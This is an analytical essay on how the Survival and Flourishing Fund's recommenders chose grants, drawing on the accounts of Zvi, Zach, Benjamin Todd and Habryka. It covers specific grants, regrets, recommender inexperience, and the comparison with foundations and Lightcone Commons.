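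The disputed number made little difference to whether ALLFED was worth funding. Zvi hadn't used it in his calculation, and ALLFED's paper had found that its conclusion reversed only if three to five of the most important assumptions were all pessimistic at once. The panel's concern was whether it could trust a group that left an error in place.

Zvi penalised ALLFED only moderately, because averaging experts' guesses is usually sensible and he thought most scientists would have missed the problem. He also blamed funders who push applicants to produce the highest possible impact figure. He thought that if ALLFED had corrected its figure, people would have said it was admitting to inflating its impact. He suspected, without giving examples, that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, two much larger organisations that evaluate charities, had made similar errors and would be no keener to correct them.

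The dispute probably cost ALLFED some money, but it's hard to say how much. The recommenders broadly agreed to fund it anyway. Zvi wrote that the recommender who thought ALLFED could use the most money determined the size of the grant, so a sceptic could have reduced it only by persuading that recommender. The correction came after the round, too late to affect the $979,000 grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended far less than that for ALLFED in the 2024 and 2025 rounds. In 2024 it recommended $65,000 from the Freedom Track and $49,000 from the synthetic mean recommender. A year later it recommended $30,000, less than the $40,000 that speculators had already approved. This happened even though Zvi had become far more interested in nuclear risk after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In his 2024 guide, Zvi wrote that the earlier doubts and the possible benefits were essentially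 unchanged. He still didn't know whether the food technology would work, because finding out more would have taken a lot of time.

### Better science, or just more of it

Several applicants in 2021 wanted to improve science. Zvi asked whether each would help people think for themselves or help them produce more work that merely looks like science. He liked the ideas behind New Science, PrivateARPA and a Carnegie Mellon project called SocialMinds, provided the people could carry them out, but only New Science convinced him that its people could.

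His doubts about rejecting PrivateARPA come from the notes he lost, and he didn't report learning anything afterwards that made it look better.

Zvi's first instinct was that Ought would do harm, because its research tools ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that could speed up the routine parts of research but not the thinking. He also worried that if a model evaluated papers, researchers would tailor their papers to it, and that the model's errors would be nearly impossible to find. His colleagues were more positive, often because they knew and trusted the people at Ought.

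Zvi eventually decided that Ought would probably do slightly more good than harm. He stopped trying to talk others out of funding it, and didn't investigate further because he was never going to be excited enough to fund it himself. Jessica Taylor, a LessWrong commenter, later explained to him that Ought was also testing whether people could make AI safe by splitting a large task into small pieces and checking that the AI handled each piece as intended. He had strong doubts about that approach too, and wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if Ought turned out to be harmful.

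The European Biostasis Foundation works on cryonics, the preservation of bodies in the hope of reviving them one day. Zvi liked that it was testing which techniques work. He also thought people might care more about the future if they expected to see it, as he had noticed in himself after signing up with a cryonics company. But he felt he should have been able to find something better, and said the foundation passed partly because the other applications were so weak. The same application might well have failed in 2024, when he had more good options than money.

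He was much more enthusiastic about Emergent Ventures India, which he had invited to apply. He trusted the economist Tyler Cowen to pick promising people and make them more ambitious, and thought it absurd that the programme should be short of money. In 2024 he gave its parent programme, Emergent Ventures, his highest confidence rating even though it hadn't applied to that round. He still considered the 2021 grant a great way to develop talent, but he didn't say what the people it supported had done since.

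### A candid phone call

Zvi spoke to the Charter Cities Institute in 2021, hoping it would help build cities that allow things rich countries forbid. His test was whether a city would permit challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He made it fairly obvious which answer he wanted, but the institute told him that this wasn't what it did. He was delighted by its honesty. Without such freedoms, though, he thought the cities would mainly make poor places richer, a goal he supported but considered outside the round's mission.

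The published figures don't show whether Zvi contributed to the institute's disputed grant in 2024. In his guide that year, he gave the institute medium confidence and called it a great choice for donors who don't expect AI to transform the world soon. He does expect that, so this was advice for people who disagree with him and doesn't mean he had changed his mind about the institute's relevance to SFF.

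### Groups that pass money on or seek influence

Some of the largest grants in 2021 went to organisations that would pass the money on or use it to gain influence. Zvi accepted several of them without much enthusiasm:

- **Alpenglow** received $885,000. Zvi thought it had the best case of any group seeking access to powerful people, because it was getting results and the people it helped would use the access well. He still thought SFF had paid more than its fair share.
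- **The EA Infrastructure Fund** received $699,000, which he called overkill. Then he wondered whether he was wrong, since giving money to individuals can work better than giving it to organisations, and said he would have to look into it further.
- **The Long-Term Future Fund** received the largest grant of the round. His notes said most of its choices seemed reasonable, but later he worried that it might be choosing grants in order to seem reasonable. One of its clear successes, in his view, was its support for the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for Wentworth's research directly, which is some evidence that the smaller fund had spotted him early.
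- **The Center on Long-Term Risk** received $1.218 million. Its focus on s-risks bothered Zvi, but he liked the details of its research, and it had a plan for keeping that focus from doing harm.

He was much harsher about the two groups that wanted company founders and heirs to pledge money. He called them "deeply terrible" but didn't name them. He saw a risk of attracting people who want power, and he expected most of the money raised to go to unimportant causes or to projects that only pretend to serve important ones. He also found it hard to see why anyone would raise more when billions were already available.

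That last argument was much weaker by 2024, when good organisations were short of money. The Main Track recommended $522,000 that year for Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give over $1 million a year and runs conferences for them. Zvi included Longview in his guide, but with low confidence. He asked why such rich donors couldn't pay for their own conferences, and said that groups focused on getting others to give always made him nervous.

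### The public lists

In his guides, Zvi rates each organisation's need for money and his confidence that it is a good choice. Even a low confidence rating is praise, since most of the 2024 applicants didn't make the list, though some organisations asked him to leave them out. The ratings are advice for outside donors, so a high rating doesn't mean he thought SFF should have given more. For example, he considered regranting groups the wrong choice for SFF but reasonable for a small donor without time for research. His preferred regranter for a large donation was SFF itself.

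Zvi judged the AI Futures Project the strongest application of the 2024 round, excluding any where he had a conflict of interest. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and apparently risked most of his wealth to keep the right to criticise the company. SFF recommended $505,000, most of it from the Freedom Track. In his 2025 guide, Zvi wrote that the decision had "already paid off big". The American vice president had read *AI 2027*, the project's forecast of how AI might develop, and taken it seriously. SFF recommended another $2.035 million that year, and the project no longer needed money.

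This is the best example of a recommender judging a pick by what happened afterwards. The group became influential, which was one of Zvi's hopes, but this example doesn't show whether *AI 2027* made a disaster less likely or whether the project would have managed without SFF's money.

Other groups with his highest confidence rating got very little in 2024:

| Group | Work | Total, 2024 | From Freedom Track, 2024 | Total, 2025 | From Freedom Track, 2025 |
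|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Youth activism on AI | $50,000 | $21,000 | $516,000 | $504,000 |
| The Future Society | AI standards and policy | $97,000 | $0 | $336,000 | $336,000 |
| SaferAI | AI standards, mainly in Europe | $95,000 | $0 | $311,000 | $307,000 |

The Freedom Track's support for these three rose from $21,000 to $1.15 million, while its total budget only quadrupled. The larger share fits Zvi's complaint that he had run out of money for groups he liked. It could also reflect the views of the track's other two members, or better applications. The Future Society, for instance, had since helped improve the European Union's code of practice for AI companies.

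Some of Zvi's defences may well be right, but readers can't check them. In 2024 he gave high confidence to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that can speak to Republicans in their own terms. Its chief economist had at first opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and Zvi strongly disagreed with some of the economist's writing. He recommended the foundation anyway, partly because he had private reasons to believe it was effective. He also gave his highest rating to the Effective Institutions Project. Zvi wrote that it had improved safety practices at a major AI company, but the project had asked him to keep the details confidential.

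He declared his interests. In the 2025 guide, he names Lightcone as the best place to give across all categories, and discloses that he sits on the board of its former parent organisation and has known the people there for years. In both guides, he also lists Balsa and his own blog under a heading for organisations that are "literally me".

In 2025, Zvi had high confidence in AI Lab Watch, but its founder, Zach Stein-Perlman, was no longer sure it was the best use of his time and wasn't accepting funding.

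### Benjamin Todd's list

Todd (2024), another recommender that year, published his picks in December in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. He argued that other donors now had unusually good opportunities because Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, such as Republican-leaning think tanks. He estimated that groups in these categories had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others in the SFF round.

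Todd's clearest example of a group that deserved more was SecureBio, which works on biological threats and their overlap with AI. It got about $250,000, including $134,000 from the Main Track, where he served, and he would have been happy to see it get $1 million. This doesn't mean he thought the grant was a mistake, since a larger one would have taken money from other groups he may have liked just as much. The Main Track recommended $754,000 for SecureBio in 2025. Todd isn't among that year's named recommenders, so other people may have reached a similar view.

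Of his other suggestions, the Center for AI Safety and its political Action Fund had together received $2.77 million in the round, while CeSIA, which is building up the field in France, had received $48,000. He didn't give any of them a blanket recommendation.

Todd also pointed readers to the fund's own list of groups that would have received more if the round had been $5 million or $10 million larger. He warned that recommenders had thought less carefully about those amounts. One reader replied that the post had persuaded them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than planned so they could donate quickly. Nathan Labenz, a recommender in 2025, doesn't seem to have published a similar list.

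### What they regretted

Explicit regret is rare. Zvi clearly wished he had entered different numbers in at least two cases:

1. In 2021 he regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute.
2. In 2025 he regretted not giving more to the Effective Institutions Project. He had adjusted his curves to allow for the effect of matching pledges, and the result was less money than he wanted. The fund recommended $378,000, of which $358,000 was a matching pledge.

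He gave too little in both cases, and partly blamed the way the software turns curves into grant amounts. He doesn't seem to have written that he regretted making any particular grant. He objected to several 2021 grants, but these were disagreements with his colleagues. He had opposed the grant to the AI Objectives Institute from the start, and he thought the panel as a whole had been too generous to Alpenglow and the EA Infrastructure Fund. He never decided whether he had been wrong about PrivateARPA and Ought.

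Other recommenders have said even less. Todd wanted more money for a good group, which is not the same as regretting a choice. Zach wrote his post before the 2026 grants, so he had no grants to look back on yet.

None of the recommenders seems to have gone back and scored all their choices from a round. Zvi's 2024 guide covers several of the 2021 grantees, but it mentions his earlier funding of only three. He was happy to have funded Topos, undecided about ALLFED and still pleased with Emergent Ventures India. The guide doesn't include New Science, Ought or the European Biostasis Foundation.

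In 2025 he changed many of his ratings from the year before, mostly because of news about the organisations. He lowered SaferAI's rating because its leader was leaving to start a company. He lowered his rating of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, partly because Britain's government had changed and partly because he worried its proposals were too moderate. He raised the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's rating after seeing more of its director's work. If he had last looked at a group in 2024 and heard nothing since, he trusted his old rating a little less.

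## What the accounts show about the quality of decisions

None of the recommenders has scored a whole round in hindsight, so they mostly give overall impressions of how good the decisions were. Those impressions are more favorable than their complaints about time and software might suggest.

In 2021 Zvi wrote that there was "remarkably little" behind grants of six and seven figures, and that the panel had far too little time and help for grants of that size. Yet he had only praise for how well his colleagues worked within effective altruist assumptions. He accepted that readers who reject those assumptions might find the grants horrifying, however carefully chosen. By 2024 SFF was his preferred regranter for a large donation. After his fourth round, he wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that his overall view was still positive but much work remained.

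In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach called the funding decisions "moderately good". He guessed that they achieve over half the value a better system would get from the same budget. He graded SFF "meh" for making good grants, "poor" for speed and flexibility, and "meh to poor" for predictability. He also considered the fund substantially net-positive, ignoring the chance that it crowds out similar efforts. The second 2026 recommender endorsed the whole post.

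Zach's estimate of "over half" covers a wide range. Suppose the good a fund does rises in proportion to its money. If SFF achieves 60% of what it could, a system that achieved all of it could match the $34.33 million round of 2025 with about $20.6 million. If SFF achieves 90%, that system would need about $30.9 million. Readers who accept Zach's estimate could therefore still disagree about whether SFF needs replacing.

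Zach wrote before the funders had decided the 2026 grants, and he based his estimate on earlier rounds, guesses about the current one and reasoning from how the process works. He saw the process himself, but he knew little more than an outsider about the results. Zvi's accounts are limited in much the same way, except in a few cases, such as the AI Futures Project, where he could point to something a grantee later achieved.

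Tallinn's own behaviour is also evidence. A funder sees the recommenders' reasoning before settling how much to give. Habryka explained this to Austin Chen, in *podcast austin and oli on funding and incubating projects*: a funder who expected to give $2 million can give $200,000 instead, or nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists eleven rounds from the end of 2019 through 2024, and in none of them did the total fall below the advance estimate. In five it was well above:

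| Round | Advance estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, first half | $0.8–1.5 million | $1.82 million |
| 2020, second half | $2.5–3 million | $3.63 million |
| 2022, second half | $8 million | $10 million |
| 2023, first half | $10 million | $21 million |
| 2024, main round | $5–15 million | $19.86 million |

Tallinn apparently liked what he saw, but his increased giving doesn't show that the decisions were good, since he could have trusted bad advice. He may also have given more because he had become richer, felt more urgency about AI or started from cautious estimates.

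### How far experts agree elsewhere

Experts often disagree about grants, so disagreement at SFF doesn't by itself show that the fund chose poor judges. In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health and had 43 reviewers evaluate 25 applications for cancer research. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than scores for two different applications.

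The NIH result exaggerates how random grant review is, because NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects and they probably differed little in quality. Elena Erosheva and colleagues showed in 2021 that agreement can look like zero among the best proposals even when reviewers agree fairly well across the full range. SFF's recommenders also work mostly with applications left after speculators have removed the weakest, so you'd expect them to disagree a lot about which of the rest are best.

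Disagreement has different consequences at SFF, though, because one enthusiastic recommender can get a group funded. Suppose six recommenders each estimate how much good an applicant would do, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30%. The average of the six estimates has a standard deviation of about 12%, but the highest estimate will be too high by about 38% on average, or 49% with twelve recommenders. A process that follows the most enthusiastic recommender will therefore tend to fund applicants that someone has overrated.

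On the other hand, the enthusiast may know something the others don't, such as how the applicant performed in a previous job, in which case the highest estimate may be the most accurate. The case for the S-process depends on this happening often enough to make up for the overrating. The accounts don't provide a way to tell how often it does, and neither do the grant tables, which record who paid but not what each recommender thought.

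### Inexperienced recommenders

Zach gave several reasons why SFF's decisions fall short. One is that many recommenders lacked experience or the information that professional grantmakers have, and he considered several of them "predictably bad choices". He didn't name them, and no other account describes the 2026 panel's qualifications, so the only support for this criticism is his word and the second recommender's general endorsement.

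Zach doubted that the funder could limit the harm from a bad recommender enough by giving that person no money to direct. A bad recommender still occupies one of only six places on the Main Track and influences the synthetic mean recommender, which gives everyone equal weight. In 2025 the synthetic mean directed $3.58 million, so each of the twelve recommenders had influence over roughly $300,000 of it.

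Zach would like more professional grantmakers on the panel. Habryka, who is also a critic of SFF, disagrees. He told Chen that he doesn't believe grantmaking benefits from specialisation, and that full-time grantmakers suffer from not experiencing things for themselves. He thinks Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) stayed on track because many of its staff also did research and published their ideas, and that it has since stopped doing this.

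If he's right, SFF benefits from choosing recommenders whose main work is something else. Zvi similarly argues that he can evaluate these groups because he spends his time understanding the field and writing about it. But the disagreement is partly about what counts as experience. A researcher may judge a research proposal very well and still not know how to find out whether another donor has already offered to fund it.

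SFF has moved towards specialists in one part of its programme, the 2026 theme rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It expected to distribute a total of $6–12 million in these rounds, compared with $14–28 million across the three tracks of the main round, which Zach criticised.

### What carries over from year to year

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* says that SFF has no institutional knowledge. The essay appears to be by Zach too, rather than by a second witness, since its author was planning to write about an experience with SFF. The unsigned reply, evidently from someone who knows how SFF works, called the claim an overstatement because three to six recommenders typically return, paid staff at SFC stay on, and a lasting group of 30 to 40 speculators evaluates applications before each round.

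The two sides disagree less than it seems. If three to six of a panel's twelve members have served before, six to nine haven't, which fits Zach's statement that most recommenders were new. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named three recommenders in both 2024 and 2025, and none of them was on the Main Track, which directed about $15 million in 2025, or 44% of the money. Some Main Track members may have served earlier or anonymously.

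If a quarter to a half of the panel returns each year, few members would soon remember earlier evaluations. Of twelve people who evaluated a group, only one to three would still be on the panel two years later.

The staff and speculators make up for some of this, but perhaps not the part Zach cares about most. Staff may know how to run a round but not whether a particular group kept its promises. Speculators may follow some applicants for years, but they mainly influence which applications get into a round. Some of what Zvi knows about past applicants is in his private Obsidian notes, which a new recommender can't read unless he shares them.

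A foundation can make one employee responsible for a grantee. That employee can check how the grantee used its last grant, give advice, and offer more money if it does something differently. An SFF recommender can only say what they'd like the grantee to do. The grantee has little reason to listen, because it doesn't know whether the same recommender will be back next year or how much money they will direct.

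### Reserves and other donors

Zach also thought recommenders paid too little attention to how long an applicant's money would last. Two groups might have equally good projects and each spend $100,000 a month, but one has enough cash for three months and the other for 18. A recommender who looks only at the projects will value a grant to each about equally, even though the second group could wait for next year's round.

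The schedule makes this worse. SFF takes about five months from the application deadline to the decision, so the group with three months of cash would run out before hearing back. Speculation grants are supposed to prevent that, and according to Ethan, speculators approved over $8 million of them in April and May 2026. Five months may not be unusually slow. Lightcone Commons puts the average for charitable grants at over six months, though it has an interest in making existing funders look slow.

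How much other donors will cover is harder to find out. Zach wrote that in many cases Good Ventures is happy for other AI safety donors to skip the groups it fully funds and support good projects that it won't fund. A recommender who doesn't know which groups Good Ventures fully funds can give a large grant that changes very little.

At least two recommenders did think about this in 2024. Zvi asked who else would fund each group, and Todd built his list of recommendations partly around the areas Good Ventures had left. So recommenders could do this within the process, but most of their colleagues may not have. The grant tables don't list reserves or other donors' plans, so an outsider can't check how common the mistake is.

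SFF does more to inform other donors after a round. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends amounts to give groups on top of what Tallinn provided. That helps donors who haven't yet decided, but not a recommender who needed to know those donors' plans months earlier.

### Compared with a staffed foundation

The essay's author didn't know whether an S-process or a foundation is better, and blamed SFF's problems mostly on poor execution. A foundation can act quickly, make unusual pledges and keep sensitive grants private. Its staff can also spend their time finding good projects instead of competing for the funder's approval.

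One commenter added that foundations can decide a project should exist and then look for people to do it. A recommender who serves for a few months can't promise those people money. Another commenter, who does this kind of grantmaking in reproductive genetics, said each grant takes at least days of work, and more often weeks or months, and that this work is easily wasted without a reasonably firm budget.

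SFF can still seek out particular projects. In 2024 it set up an Initiative Committee that makes grants outside the S-process, without waiting for applications. It also ran a separate S-process round for hardware that could enforce rules on how people use AI chips, and expected to distribute $4.1 million.

Zach's story supports Habryka's argument that recommenders criticise each other more than foundation staff do. Zach objected to the curves that stopped at $1.7 million, and his colleague changed them. In 2021 recommenders also talked each other out of funding several organisations that some of them considered harmful. One reader of *SFF is very suboptimal* couldn't recall a foundation grantmaker ever writing a public post about why their foundation was doing a poor job.

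But recommenders have their own reasons to please the funder. The essay argued that they will say what the funder wants to hear and recommend grants the funder will like, probably more than foundation staff do, because the funder is watching them more closely. A recommender may readily attack a colleague's favourite applicant but still avoid questioning the funder's view of the world. Some recommenders do question it, as Zvi did in 2021 when he expressed doubts about effective altruism, although Tallinn had deliberately looked for a range of perspectives.

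Habryka's claim about foundations rests on his own experience and reasoning. Neither he nor Zach compared grants that SFF and a foundation made from the same pool of applicants, so their disagreement is about incentives, not about which method has done more good. Habryka's praise for the staff who used to publish their reasoning suggests that a foundation can get some of the same scrutiny from the public. SFF gets less public scrutiny than it could because few recommenders write about their choices.

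### What happened after the complaints

SFF planned to announce the main-round recommendations in September 2026. No table of the results seems to be widely available, although SFF may have published one without much notice, so Zach's guesses about the round are still unconfirmed. His prediction that most of his Main Track colleagues would call the experience negative is the easiest to test, because SFF could survey them. Ethan said SFF would collect feedback and interview recommenders as the round ended, but no findings seem to be public.

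A table of grants would help readers assess some of the complaints by showing, for example, how much went to advocacy groups and the grants that recommenders publicly opposed. It couldn't show whether a different system would have done almost twice as much good.

Habryka told Chen that SFF had blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations during the 2026 round, although about 25 of them had been expecting the money. He put the total at between $3 million and $10 million. He said the block finally pushed him to build his own platform. Chen warns that the AI-generated transcript sometimes distorts what the speakers meant.

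Zach independently mentioned policies meant to limit advocacy funding, so two people reported the policy. Only Habryka gave the number of groups and the amount of money, and he was about to launch a competitor. If he's broadly right, the organisers were at fault for the blocked grants, not the recommenders, and better training or more reading time for the panel wouldn't have helped those groups pay their staff that spring.

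The second recommender's unpublished concern may have been about the same policy, since SFF wanted to settle a final version in September, but this is a guess. Without the write-up, there is no second detailed account to support Zach's. SFF's request for a delay was understandable if the policy was still changing, but it also kept the most worrying point from the public during the round.

The clearest change is Habryka's platform. In *Lightcone Commons* he listed first-round pledges totaling about $24.3 million. These include $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that other funders gave as much, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Good Ventures. The first round's grants are now final, and the platform's website has a report on them.

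| Complaint about SFF | What SFF has | What Lightcone Commons does |
|---|---|---|
| One slow round a year | Speculation grants between rounds | Rounds every three months, plus direct grants |
| Recommenders judge subjects they don't know | Specialist panels in theme rounds | Evaluators can stick to their own field |
| Little memory of past applicants | Returning recommenders, staff and speculators | Evaluators can stay on, and their shared comments carry over |
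| Other donors' plans are hard to see | Matching pledges and lists of further opportunities | Several large donors share one round |

Putting Tallinn and Moskovitz in the same round could do more to address the Good Ventures problem than anything SFF has tried, because the software can show each of them what the other would fund. Tallinn's pledge also suggests that he thought the alternative was worth testing, but it doesn't show that he agrees with Zach about SFF, which was still running its largest programme of rounds that year.

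Funders on the new platform pay a 5% fee, or $1 million on $20 million of grants, though large donors pay a lower rate. SFF's process also costs money. In 2024, for example, SFC advertised for one software engineer at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. If the good done rises in proportion to the money, the new platform has to choose grants that are up to 5% better to make up for its fee, depending on how much SFF costs to run. That should not be hard if Zach is right that SFF could be doing much better.

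Habryka has also made meetings optional, even though he considers mutual criticism one of the main benefits of an S-process. He expects funders to give less money to evaluators who don't engage with their colleagues. This incentive could work well if funders read the debates. He suggests that funders who don't already know an evaluator spend about 10 hours reading and watching before they choose whom to trust, but busy donors may skip this and pick the most famous evaluator.
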